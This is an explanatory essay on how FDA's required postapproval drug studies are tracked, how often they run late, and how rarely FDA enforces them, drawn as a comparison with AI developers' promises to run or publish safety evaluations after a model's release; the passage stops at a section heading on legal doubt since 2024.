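# Drug studies left unfinished after approval, and what they suggest about AI safety evaluations promised for later

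## Approval before all the evidence is in: the background

In the United States, a company may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. FDA often approves a drug while some questions about it are still open, and the company then owes further studies, which it carries out while patients are already taking the drug. Many of those studies are finished late, and some are never finished. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make similar promises, releasing a model and saying that a safety test, or the report of one, will follow. Drug regulators have decades of experience with what happens to tests promised for later, compared with a few years for AI developers.

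### How a drug reaches the market

According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, federal regulation of drugs began in 1906, but that year's law let manufacturers sell a drug without showing that it was safe or effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a tranquilizer marketed in Europe, caused deaths and birth defects.

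A drug is first tested in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it in people, the company developing it (the sponsor, in FDA's vocabulary) must send FDA the animal results and the plan for the trial, and FDA has 30 days to object. Trials in people then run in three phases, and *Step 3*, an FDA web page on clinical research, gives the usual size of each. Phase I enrolls 20 to 100 volunteers and lasts several months; researchers look for the dose that the body tolerates and for immediate side effects. Phase II enrolls up to several hundred people who have the disease and lasts up to two years. Phase III enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Researchers find out in phase III whether the drug helps, and most of the safety data come from it. According to FDA, about 70% of drugs move on from phase I, 33% from phase II and 25 to 30% from phase III, so 6 or 7 of every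 100 drugs that enter phase I move on from all three.

The sponsor then sends its results to FDA in a new drug application. Reviewers ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks in the proposed use, what the label should contain, and whether the manufacturing methods will keep the drug's strength and purity constant. FDA aims to decide in about ten months, or six for a priority drug. The Merck Manual, a medical reference, estimates that the process from early development to approval can take up to ten years.

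The number of phase III trials FDA considers sufficient for approval has fallen. In 1962 Congress told the agency to look for "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades FDA took the plural to mean at least two, so that the second could check that the first result wasn't a fluke. In the 1990s it began to accept single trials more often for rare or fatal diseases. Single-trial approvals are now common. AP (2026) reported that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had been approved on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 have most often been based on one study.

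In February 2026 FDA's commissioner and a deputy, both of whom have since left, announced in a medical journal that a single trial would become the default for everything. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*, a legal analysis of the draft that FDA issued afterwards, describes a less definite policy, in which one trial plus confirmatory evidence becomes a routine path to approval but not the default. Either way, requiring less evidence before approval leaves more for later studies to settle.

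### What trials before approval cannot show

Even extensive trials leave gaps. The FDA tells patients in *Step 5*, its page on monitoring after sale, that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety on the day of approval.

Part of the reason is that phase III trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in phase III, which is the upper end of the usual range. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. The sponsor would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would hardly prove that the drug was to blame. If a million people take the drug once it is on sale, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

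Drug trials can end before slow harms appear. In a guideline on drugs for long-term use, FDA considers 300 to 600 patients usually enough to observe delayed harms that affect between 0.5% and 5% of users. It adds that some serious harms may appear only after more than six months of treatment, so some patients should take the drug for a full year, and it accepts 100 patients as enough for this. If a harm affects one patient in a hundred within the year, a group of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no case (0.99^100 is about 0.37). Trials that last one to four years also cannot show what a drug does over twenty years.

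Most early trials leave out children because researchers want safety results from adults before they expose a child to the drug. A drug can therefore be ready for adults well before anyone knows the right dose for a six-year-old. Adult patients in ordinary practice also differ from the people in trials. They have other illnesses, take other medicines, or do not get enough of the drug for long enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that these differences often make drugs less effective in practice.

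The last gap concerns benefit. Cancer patients want to live longer or feel better, but measuring that may take years, whereas a scan can show within months whether a tumor has shrunk. Researchers call a substitute measure like tumor shrinkage a surrogate endpoint. If FDA accepts it, patients get the drug sooner. But a drug can shrink tumors without extending anyone's life, and only a trial that measures survival can settle whether a particular drug does both. This gap is more serious than the others because FDA does not yet know that the drug helps patients. A drug whose rare side effects are still unknown has at least been shown to work.

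### How a company comes to owe a study

A phase IV study is any study of a drug that is already on sale. Sponsors run some of these studies for their own purposes and owe others to FDA. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, published annually, defines two kinds of owed study. A postmarketing requirement (PMR) is a study that the sponsor must carry out under law or regulation. A postmarketing commitment (PMC) is a study that the sponsor has agreed in writing to carry out but is not legally required to.

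Older documents don't distinguish requirements from commitments. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* explains that the agency used to call both "commitments" and separated the terms because the law now treats them differently. In 2008 FDA still used the old term when it described the information it requests from such studies as "important but not necessary for market approval". That description fits a voluntary study well enough, but it is a poor fit for a trial meant to show whether the drug works.

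A requirement can arise by four legal routes:

- Accelerated approval: FDA approves a drug on a surrogate or other early measure thought likely to predict benefit, on condition that the sponsor completes a later trial, the confirmatory trial, to show that the benefit is real.
- The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA): sponsors of certain new drugs must study them in children, but FDA may approve the drug for adults first and defer the children's studies.
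- The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA): FDA may require a study, at approval or afterwards, to assess a known serious risk, to follow up signs of one, or to look for an unexpected one where the data suggest that it could exist. Before this law it could not order a safety study on those grounds.
- The animal efficacy rule: where trials of a drug's benefit in people would be unethical or impossible, as with an antidote to nerve gas, FDA may approve it on evidence from animals. The sponsor then owes a study in people if an emergency ever brings the drug into use. Without an emergency the study stays pending indefinitely, and nobody is at fault.

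FDA has used these routes unevenly. The inspector general of HHS, FDA's parent department, counted 1,256 requirements for drugs in fiscal years 2008 to 2014, excluding biological products such as vaccines, in *FDA Is Issuing More Postmarketing Requirements, but Challenges with Oversight Persist* (2016). FDA issued 657 of them under FDAAA, 544 under PREA, 54 under accelerated approval and one under the animal rule. Accelerated approval made up only about 4% of the total, although the case for a drug approved that way depends on the required trials.

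Each study normally has a timetable, with dates for the final protocol (the detailed plan), the end of the study and the final report, and the sponsor must report its progress to FDA every year. An outsider can therefore often find out who must complete which study, and by when. FDA also publishes a yearly count of the studies that have fallen behind, and since 2007 it has been able to fine sponsors over some of them. But its strongest power over a company is to refuse approval, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that the agency's position changes markedly once it has approved a drug.

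### How developers build, test and release an AI model

The AI models at issue are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each is a neural network, in which a very large set of numbers, called weights, determines how the software turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. The training program feeds the network some text, compares the network's prediction of the next word (or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Then, in post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers and rewards success at tasks, so that the model follows instructions, writes working code and refuses certain requests.

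During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same project can behave quite differently, especially if one was saved before post-training and the other after it. The checkpoint that testers examine may not be the one that users later get.

A model counts as released once people outside the company can use it, even if the developer labels it "preview" or "experimental." The developer can then change the model's weights, add tools such as web search, or adjust the filters on what users can ask, sometimes under the same product name. A drug company, by contrast, generally needs FDA approval before it changes an approved drug's formulation, dosage strength or label. No American agency has that role for AI models. Developers decide for themselves when a model is ready, subject to any disclosure laws that apply.

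A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers may ask the model expert-level virology questions, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or compare how far novices get in a difficult procedure with and without the model. They switch off the safeguards for some tests to measure the most the model can do. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Any score applies only to the checkpoint and tools tested, so applying it to another version requires an argument that the result still holds.

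The developer describes a model's testing and safeguards in a published system card, also called a model card. The developer's safety framework is a more general published policy on which tests it will run, when it will run them, and what it will do about the results. Under such a framework, the developer might commit to testing each major model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, and to adding stronger safeguards if the score passes a stated threshold.

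### Three promises that sound alike

Suppose a developer releases a model in March and announces that its biological weapons evaluation "will follow". The announcement can mean three things, which people often confuse.

The developer may not have run the test yet and may plan to run it in June. Until it does, even the developer doesn't know the result, and the public is already using the model. A drug sponsor with an unfinished safety study is in much the same position.

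A developer may also have run the test in February and plan to publish the report in June. The developer then knew the result before release and had the chance to act on it, but outsiders can't check the method or dispute the conclusion until the report is out. Medicine has this problem too. The law requires trial results to be posted publicly within a year, but Kaplan found that the average time was longer than that for drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

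The developer might instead plan to test its next model, due in the autumn, and never test the March model. If the autumn model is more capable and proves harmless, that gives some reassurance about the March model. If it proves dangerous, nobody will know whether the March model, which people will have been using for half a year, was dangerous too. A drug sponsor could not meet a study requirement by testing its next product, because the requirement applies to the drug that FDA approved.

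"Deferred evaluation" covers all of these cases, but they call for different remedies. A developer with a finished report needs to do little more than decide to publish it. A test that has not begun requires staff, computing time and often outside experts, which the developer will also need for its next model. If the developer has moved the test to a later model, a deadline for that test does not help people using the current one. Outsiders often cannot tell which case applies, because until something is published they cannot distinguish a test the developer kept to itself from one it never ran.

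The promises also differ in legal force. When no law requires a developer to keep its promise to test, that promise resembles a postmarketing commitment more than a postmarketing requirement, and it may not include a date. AI developers promise to test later, to publish later, or to test the next model instead. Medicine's long record mostly covers the first kind of promise, made by companies that often had a legal duty to keep it. The question is what we can learn from that record about all three.

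## How many studies are overdue: FDA's count and what it hides

On September 30, 2024, the end of the US government's fiscal year, drug companies owed FDA 1,636 required studies, and 489 of these (30%) were off schedule. They also owed 386 studies that they had agreed to do but were not legally required to do, and 79 of these (20%) were off schedule. FDA compiles these totals every year and describes them favorably, saying that most open studies "were progressing on schedule".

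FDA's totals are more than a year and a half old when they are published. FDA announced the fiscal 2024 figures on April 24, 2026, almost 19 months after the date they describe, in a notice titled *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026). The fiscal 2023 figures, in the 2025 notice of the same title, came out 20 months after that fiscal year ended. At the end of August 2026, fiscal 2024 was the newest year on FDA's list of annual reports. At that pace, the fiscal 2025 figures will come out in the spring of 2027.

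Some of the information is even older because companies don't always send FDA their annual status reports. In fiscal 2024, FDA expected 750 of these reports. It received 583 on time and 66 late, and the other 101 did not arrive that year. When a report is missing, FDA categorizes the study using the latest information it has, so a study that was on schedule in 2022 may still be counted as on schedule. Among makers of biological products, 17% of required studies were off schedule, compared with 35% for other drugs, but 18% of their reports were missing, compared with 12%. Outdated information may therefore make the record for biologics look slightly better than it is.

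### What counts as on schedule

FDA sorts open studies into five categories:

- Pending: the study has not started, and its planned start date has not passed.
- Ongoing: the study is running to its original timetable or ahead of it.
- Submitted: the company has sent FDA a final report.
- Delayed: the study is behind its original timetable.
- Terminated: the company stopped the study early and has not sent a final report.

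FDA counts pending, ongoing and submitted studies as on schedule, and delayed and terminated ones as off schedule. A study leaves the count when FDA accepts the final report ("fulfilled") or excuses the company from doing the study ("released").

Pending is the largest category, with 616 of the 1,636 requirements. FDA is right to call these studies on schedule, since a trial due to start in 2027 can't be late in 2024, but they don't show that companies do the work on time. If we leave them out, 489 of the remaining 1,020 requirements (48%) are off schedule.

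FDA's count includes only open studies. A study finished on time drops out once FDA accepts its report, while one that is five years late is still counted every year. Late studies therefore accumulate in the count, and neither 30% nor 48% is the chance that a newly required study will run late. A study is also off schedule if the company misses the date for its final protocol, even if the final report isn't due for years. FDA doesn't publish how late each study is, and its total counts a protocol that is a week late the same as a trial that is six years late.

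Other rules make the record look better than it is. If a company submits its final report four years late, its study moves from "delayed" to "submitted", which counts as on schedule. There were 185 submitted requirements in September 2024, but the totals don't show how many were submitted on time. The "on schedule" label has confused professional readers too. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists, reported that 70% of the open requirements were "submitted on time", but companies had submitted final reports for 11% of them.

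FDA usually measures lateness against the original timetable, even if it has since agreed to give the company more time. The one exception is children's studies under PREA. If FDA extends the deadline for one of these, the new date replaces the original, and a study that was about to be late counts as on schedule.

FDA can also close a requirement without getting the study it originally asked for, as it did with about a third of the 237 requirements it closed in fiscal 2024. It accepted the company's work in 156 cases. In 62 it excused the company because the study was no longer feasible or the product was off the market, and in the other 19 it excused the company and issued a revised requirement. Excusing a company is often sensible, such as when its drug is no longer sold. But a revised requirement is a new entry, so a late study can disappear from the count and return as one that isn't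 due yet.

### The studies that FDA required in fiscal 2018

A better way to judge the system is to track what became of all the studies from a single year. FDA publishes these outcomes for the seven most recent fiscal years. The oldest is fiscal 2018, so by September 2024 companies had had six to seven years to do that year's studies.

| Status in September 2024 | Requirements from fiscal 2018 | Commitments from fiscal 2018 |
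|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Ongoing | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Pending | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Excused | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

FDA says that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, and gives the 35% as its example. Fulfilled requirements were the largest category, but 35% is less than half. Even excluding the 64 excused studies, companies had fulfilled only 112 of 252 requirements (44%). Of the 140 requirements still open, 75 (54%) were delayed, compared with 30% of open requirements from all years.

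Later years look better mainly because their studies have had less time to become delayed. The delayed share is 16% for requirements from fiscal 2022, 7% for 2023 and 1% for 2024. FDA's average across all seven years is 16%, but it depends heavily on how many of the studies have had time to be late.

The year-by-year figures leave out the oldest cases. Of the 485 requirements delayed in September 2024, 325 dated from fiscal 2018 or later. The other 160 were at least seven years old, and FDA doesn't break them down by year. Outsiders would struggle to fill the gap, because FDA's public database drops a study a year after it closes. To find out how many of the 2012 requirements companies eventually fulfilled, they would need old copies of the database or old annual reports.

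### Why the voluntary studies do better

Companies fulfilled 69% of their commitments from fiscal 2018 but only 35% of their requirements. It seems odd that they more often finished the studies that the law doesn't require.

One possible explanation is that the voluntary studies are easier. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, an analysis of products that FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, found that only 15% of commitments were clinical studies. The great majority concerned quality control of the product, such as checking a tablet's stability, which doesn't require recruiting patients.

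But FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its annual count. Of the 331 commitments in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, companies had to report to FDA on only 89. Those 89 included 27 new clinical trials and 15 commitments to complete or report trials already running, or 47% in total. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 28% of requirements from fiscal 2008 to 2014 were clinical trials. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different categories and years, but it doesn't support the idea that the voluntary studies in FDA's count do better because fewer of them are trials.

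Children's studies probably explain more of the gap between requirements and commitments. They make up a large part of the requirements, and companies often have to wait for safety results in adults before starting them. Without the children's studies required under PREA, 237 of 1,016 open requirements (23%) were off schedule in September 2024, not far from the 20% for commitments. FDA doesn't break down the fiscal 2018 studies by the law that required them, so nobody can make the same comparison for that group, where the gap is much wider.

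The trials that were already running also had a head start. In addition, a company can resist promising a trial that it expects to be slow or expensive, but it has to accept a requirement. This last point is a guess, since FDA does not publish the negotiations.

Voluntary studies that companies finish can also be late. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that companies posted results for nearly all the new trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry, but posted the vast majority of them after the date FDA had scheduled for the final report.

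### Lateness under each law

FDA also reports the open requirements by the law or rule that created them. The shares in this table follow from its figures:

| Legal authority | Open | Off schedule | Share off schedule | Share without pending studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREA (children's studies) | 620 | 252 | 41% | 66% |
| FDAAA (safety studies) | 885 | 218 | 25% | 40% |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% | 23% |
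| Animal efficacy rule | 18 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

This order may reflect the penalties FDA can threaten, since fewer studies run late where the penalty is heavier. FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company neglects its confirmatory trial after accelerated approval, and it can fine a company that neglects a safety study under FDAAA. If a company neglects a children's study, FDA can't withdraw approval for that reason, though it can treat the drug as misbranded and take enforcement action.

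The difference can't be safely attributed to the penalties. Commitments carry no penalty, yet only 20% of them are off schedule, a smaller share than for safety studies, which are backed by fines. The work also differs, since researchers have to find enough sick children of the right ages for a pediatric study, while a confirmatory trial may already be enrolling patients when FDA approves the drug. If a company withdraws a drug, FDA can excuse the unfinished trial, which then leaves the count of open studies. The accelerated approval group is also so small that nine more late trials would have made its late share about equal to that of the safety studies.

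The extensions for children's studies, by contrast, lower the PREA figure, so the gap between PREA and the rest would be even wider on the original timetables.

The table is not enough to measure the effect of a penalty, because it includes neither similar studies under different penalties nor the same kind of study before and after a change in the law.

### How poor records hid both late and finished studies

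All of these figures rely on records that were unusable for a long time. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Postmarketing Studies of Prescription Drugs* (1996) found that FDA had no formal procedures for monitoring promised studies and no effective tool for tracking them.

Ten years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *FDA's Monitoring of Postmarketing Study Commitments* (2006). By then FDA had a database of 2,353 studies for drugs approved in fiscal years 1990 to 2004, with a start date for 6% of them and an original completion date for 21%. Of the 336 annual status reports due in fiscal 2004, companies did not send 27, and another 92 contained nothing about the open studies. FDA staff had checked the accuracy of only 65 of the remaining 217. Reviewers told the investigators that monitoring these studies was not generally a top priority, and one compared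 finding the necessary information to "looking for a needle in a haystack".

The HHS Office of Inspector General tried to determine whether companies had finished their studies on time, looking at 145 studies that FDA had accepted as fulfilled in fiscal 2004. It could judge only 18 of them, because the other 127 lacked the necessary dates. Of those 18, companies had finished three on time or early and 15 about five months late on average. FDA disputed the conclusion that it couldn't readily tell how studies were progressing, but it agreed to improve its database.

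The next year, Congress passed FDAAA, which required FDA to review its whole backlog annually. FDA took the backlog to mean every study that was open on September 27, 2007. It hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to do the first review, and the firm checked the database against letters, memos and study reports. According to FDA, the database had listed 63% of the studies as pending, 14% as submitted and 7% as delayed. After the check, 14% were pending, 36% were submitted, 15% were delayed and another 14% were already fulfilled, so the outdated database had missed more finished studies than late ones.

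Much of the backlog consisted of final reports that companies had sent and FDA had not yet ruled on. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives yearly figures for its drug center, which held 1,553 of the 1,636 studies in the backlog. That total matches the number of requirements open in 2024 by coincidence. At the first review, 565 final reports were waiting for a decision from FDA. By the fourth, that number had fallen to 113, and the number of fulfilled studies had risen from 209 to 827. A good part of that early progress came from FDA staff working through the waiting reports.

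Companies often finish late studies eventually, but patients may take the drug for many years without the results. By the end of 2024 companies had fulfilled 1,119 of the 1,553 studies in the drug center's backlog (72%), and FDA had excused them from 406 (26%). Twenty-eight were still open, 14 of them delayed, more than 17 years after Congress ordered the review. The 72% is not a good forecast for today's requirements, because most of the older studies were voluntary. The 2006 investigation found that FDA had requested, rather than required, 91% of the studies in its database.

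The 2016 investigation by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that FDA's system had improved but still had some of its old faults. Of the 1,256 requirements FDA had issued since fiscal 2008, only 90, or 7%, were delayed in fiscal 2014. That share can't be compared directly with the 30% in FDA's latest figures, because the investigators included closed studies in their total and left out older requirements, and because a third of the requirements were still pending. Of the 90 delayed studies, 32 had been delayed for one year, 34 for two and 24 for three to five.

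The tracking system still could not alert staff when a company's status report was overdue, so FDA's coordinators kept their own lists. For 63 of the 825 open requirements, nobody had updated the status since fiscal 2012 or earlier. Eight studies appeared to have been delayed for four or five years, but the investigators couldn't tell whether the companies were late or the entries were out of date, so they asked FDA to check. In May 2016 FDA replied that only one of the eight was still delayed.

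A late study can leave doctors prescribing from a label that lacks information the study would have added. Companies fulfilled 108 requirements in fiscal 2014, and the same investigation by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the results of 58 led FDA to ask for something further, usually a change to the drug's label. Thirty-two of those changes concerned safety.

### The dispute over the 2009 and 2010 studies

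The best-known independent check is *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017), which followed every study requirement that FDA set in 2009 and 2010. Drug Topics' *Post-approval studies aren't being conducted* reports that the requirements came from FDA's own status report, with 296 from 2009 and 318 from 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies and had not started 20%, while 25% were ongoing or delayed, according to MedShadow's *Many Required Postmarketing Studies New Drugs Never Completed*. Reuters Health reported in The Rheumatologist that 9% of the studies were delayed.

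FDA objected that 88% of all requirements were on their original schedules in fiscal 2015. Both claims can be true, because FDA included requirements from every year, many of them recent, and counted studies as on schedule if their start date had not yet arrived. Woloshin and colleagues looked at what had become of one group of requirements after several years, which is closer to what a patient would want to know.

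The 54% figure may overstate how many studies were completed. In its annual reports, FDA used to call every closed requirement "completed", including those it had excused. If the 54% follows that usage, it includes studies that nobody carried out. The equivalent figure for fiscal 2018 is 56%, since companies had fulfilled 112 of the 316 requirements and FDA had excused 64.

Despite their criticisms, the authors thought that FDA's oversight had improved since 2007, according to RAPS's *FDA disputes article*. They wanted the agency to explain publicly why it excuses companies from particular studies, and to set tighter deadlines based on how long similar studies had taken. Deadlines affect every figure in this section. FDA and the company agree on them together, and a company can look late because its deadline was unrealistic, or punctual because its deadline was generous, even if it worked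 no slower or faster than others.

FDA also says some delays are justified. In a statement published in The Rheumatologist, it said advances in science and changes in the standard of care can affect whether a study is feasible, how it should be designed, and whether anyone still needs it. Recruitment is a common problem, because patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial of it. One company told FDA in a status report that enrollment was "challenging" and behind schedule.

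FDAAA excuses a delay in a safety study if the company shows "good cause". The HHS Office of Inspector General found letters from fiscal 2014 accepting the company's explanation for five of the 45 such studies delayed that year. FDA may have accepted others earlier. It had also agreed to revised timetables for 30 of the 90 delayed studies under all the laws. None of this affects the annual count, which lists a safety study as delayed whether or not the company had a good reason.

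## The power to fine since 2007, and how rarely FDA has used it

A 2007 law gave FDA the power to fine a company that misses a deadline for a required safety study without good cause. Ten years later, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had never imposed such a fine. There is no sign that it has imposed one since, and recent court rulings have made it doubtful that it can still do so without a jury.

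### Before 2007

Before FDAAA, if FDA was worried about a side effect of a drug already on sale, it could usually only ask the maker for a written promise to investigate.

Drug makers faced little risk of punishment for breaking a promise to complete a study. In FDAnews' *Critics*, an article about FDA's figures for September 2005, John Jenkins, the head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that the agency had never withdrawn a drug because of an unfinished study and did not penalize companies for sending results late. He added that FDA would consider withdrawal in a "really serious case".

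Peter Lurie of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, told FDAnews that withdrawing a drug was FDA's only sanction, and that using it would often be bad for public health. Patients who were doing well on a drug would lose it because its maker was late with a study. He said companies knew that FDA would never withdraw a drug for this reason, so they kept missing their deadlines. He wanted FDA to be able to fine them heavily for every day of delay.

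### What Congress added

With FDAAA, Congress gave FDA something close to what Lurie wanted. If a company misses a date for a required safety study without good cause, FDA can fine it or treat the drug as misbranded. FDA told companies in its *Notice to Industry*, a web page about the new powers, that it intended to "vigorously enforce" these duties.

Congress set the basic fine at up to $250,000 per violation, and the government adjusts the amounts for inflation. The ceilings that have applied since January 28, 2026 are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026):

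- For one violation: $377,701.
- For all such violations in one proceeding: $1,510,803.
- For a violation that continues after written notice: $377,701 for the first 30 days, doubling every 30 days until it reaches $1,510,803 per 30-day period.
- For all continuing violations in one proceeding: $15,108,023.

The department labels the doubling fines in its table as penalties for breaking a drug's risk-management program, a separate duty from completing required studies. But FDA warns in its notice that a company neglecting a required study may also face additional fines if it doesn't correct the violation.

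If FDA charged the maximum for one late study, the fine would be about $378,000 for the first 30 days, $755,000 for the next 30, and $1.5 million for every 30 days after that. The total would reach the $15.1 million ceiling in the twelfth 30-day period, a little less than a year after the notice. Further delay would not increase the fine in that proceeding.

The largest possible fine, $15.1 million, is small for a successful drug. Merck's diabetes drug Januvia, the subject of FDA's first warning letter over a late safety study, had sales of roughly $4 billion in 2012. At that rate, Merck would take in $15.1 million in less than a day and a half. Sales aren't profit, but a company with a drug that size could pay it without much trouble. A company with one minor product might find even the basic fine painful.

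Legally, the misbranding power is stronger than the power to fine. A drug can be misbranded under this law even if everything on its label is true. Selling a misbranded drug is illegal, and FDA can ask a federal court to stop the sales. But patients would then lose the drug, which was Lurie's objection to withdrawal.

FDA can withdraw approval over a neglected confirmatory trial or animal-rule study, after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. For safety studies, the HHS Office of Inspector General lists fines and misbranding but not withdrawal. A company that neglects a children's study risks neither withdrawal nor an FDAAA fine. The FDAAA fines also don't cover confirmatory trials.

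### From a missed date to a fine

Suppose a company owes FDA a final protocol for a liver-safety study in June and misses the deadline. FDA may learn of this from the company's annual status report, if the company submits it and FDA staff read it. The agency then usually asks the company how far behind the study is and why, and may agree to a new timetable.

To avoid a violation, the company must show good cause for the delay, and FDA decides what counts. In March 2016, more than eight years after FDAAA became law, the agency had not yet published a definition. It proposed one in July 2023, in *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023). The proposal contains several conditions, and a company must meet all of them to show good cause, according to GMP News' *FDA's Draft Guidance on Postmarketing Noncompliance*.

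Under the draft guidance, failing to recruit enough patients is not a legitimate excuse, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Guidance Takes Drugmakers to Task on Postmarket Studies* (2023). Yet when the inspector general asked about late studies in 2016, FDA gave slow enrollment as an example of a good reason for delay. If FDA applied the draft strictly, it would reject one of the most common explanations it hears. But in February 2026 its website still marked the document as a draft and "Not for implementation", and the recommendations would not be binding even in final form.

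A company that misses a deadline without good cause can expect letters from FDA. The agency may send a notice of the missed date, then a letter about the company's failure to reply, then a memo recording that the company has not shown good cause. It may also send an "untitled letter" for less significant violations or a warning letter for more serious ones. An older edition of FDA's procedures manual calls a warning letter "informal and advisory". The letter states FDA's view without committing the agency to act, and FDA doesn't consider it a decision that the company can challenge in court.

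To impose a fine, FDA has to bring a case within its parent department, HHS. An administrative law judge, who works for the department, hears the evidence without a jury. The company can appeal to a departmental board and then to a federal court of appeals.

At every stage, FDA can extend the timetable, accept the company's excuse, send another letter, or take no further action. It never has to seek a fine, however many dates a company misses or letters it leaves unanswered. FDA can also move faster, because the long series of warnings is its own practice and the law doesn't require it to send a letter before taking enforcement action.

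### Two warning letters

In a 2016 investigation, the inspector general counted 32 letters and memos about noncompliance with requirements that FDA had set in fiscal 2008 to 2014. The investigators listed them all under fiscal 2014, but one dates from 2012, so the count must cover several years. Twenty-two concerned children's studies. Only one of the 32 was a warning letter, although FDA had ordered 657 safety studies over the same years.

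In that warning letter, sent in February 2012, FDA told the company that its product was misbranded. FDA had already written to the company seven times since May 2010: two letters asking for clarification, three follow-up emails, a formal letter about the failure to respond, and a memo concluding that the company had not shown good cause. The company answered the warning letter about a month later. After another 11 months, and almost three years after its first letter, FDA concluded that the company had dealt with every violation and closed the matter.

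*FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reported that a search of FDA's warning letters since 2012 found only one over a required study. FDA sent it to Merck for missing deadlines for a study of Januvia and a related drug, Janumet. Merck is evidently the company that the HHS Office of Inspector General mentions but doesn't name.

Some lawyers took the letter as a sign of a tougher policy. Minsk and Cohen (2012) wrote in *Enforcing Post-Marketing Requirements*, an article for other lawyers, that the letter suggested FDA "will not hesitate, when necessary" to use its powers. The next warning letter reported in the trade press came seven years later.

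The warning letter went to Lymol Medical, a Massachusetts company that sold sterile talc powder. FDA wanted an assessment of the risk from lead in the powder, which doesn't require recruiting patients. According to FDAnews' *FDA Warns Lymol Medical for Failing Postmarketing Step* (2019), FDA wrote to the company about the study in February 2018, then sent reminders, which Lymol ignored. In September, FDA sent a formal letter about the failure to respond. It released the warning letter on February 5, 2019. *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement* (Brennan, 2019) reported that FDA found Lymol had no good cause for failing to comply. This seems to be the latest such letter, though FDA may have sent others that drew no coverage.

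### No known fines

On September 22, 2017, Mezher reported that FDA spokesperson Tralisa Colby said the agency had not fined any company for failing to follow a postmarketing requirement. Woloshin and colleagues, whose study of the 2009 and 2010 requirements had prompted the question, didn't know of any such fine either.

The statement is now nine years old, and FDA doesn't appear to have updated it. The best later evidence is a 2026 survey by three lawyers, McKnight, Bender and Barrett. *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA* surveys the areas in which FDA has pursued fines and mentions cases about tobacco, mammography and medical devices, but none about drug studies. This isn't conclusive, because its table lists the FDAAA fine under the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, so the lawyers may not have looked for cases about late studies in particular. Still, drug companies' lawyers would have noticed a first fine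 of this kind, so FDA has probably never imposed one.

FDA does fine people for other violations. By November 30, 2024, it had brought 35,883 actions seeking fines over tobacco products, many of them against shops that sold to underage buyers. It has also fined small medical businesses. McKnight and colleagues describe a radiology practice and its owner who had to pay $1,158,000 for 193 violations of mammography rules, and a jaw implant maker with two employees that had to pay $170,000 for not reporting 17 adverse events.

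Tobacco cases are probably much easier to bring. An inspector can show that a shop sold a vape to a 17-year-old on a particular day. To fine a drug company for a late trial, FDA has to explain why the company's reasons for the delay weren't good enough. The company can afford better lawyers than a vape shop, and it can reply that FDA took months to comment on the protocol.

### FDA's case for warning first

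Colby attributed the absence of fines to FDA's practice of giving companies a chance to take "voluntary and prompt corrective action" before it starts enforcement. On this view, the absence is not a failure, because a company that corrects its violation after a letter has done what FDA wanted. Merck's case supports her explanation, since FDA got its corrections without a fine, and a fine would not have produced the study any sooner. A fine also would not help a company enroll patients in a trial that nobody wants to join.

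"Prompt" is harder to defend. Merck received seven messages over 21 months before the warning letter, and Lymol ignored reminders for most of a year. If FDA had started the escalating fine when it first established that either company lacked good cause, each further month of delay would have cost that company money. Instead, when a company didn't answer a letter, FDA only sent another.

About a quarter of the open safety studies were off schedule in September 2024, and FDA is known to have sent two warning letters over such studies. Many of the late companies may have had good cause. The published figures don't show how many had none, how many of those received a letter, or how soon they then finished, so they aren't enough to judge the policy fairly.

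Colby's defence works best if companies believe that FDA will fine them for ignoring its letters. McKnight and colleagues count the threat of fines as part of FDA's leverage, and it may well be, since a threat can work without being carried out. But Lurie complained before 2007 that companies had learned to disregard a sanction FDA never used, and by 2017 they had ten years of similar experience with fines. A few cases would be enough to change that, and Lymol looked like a good candidate because it had ignored its reminders and failed to show good cause.

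### The legal doubt since 2024

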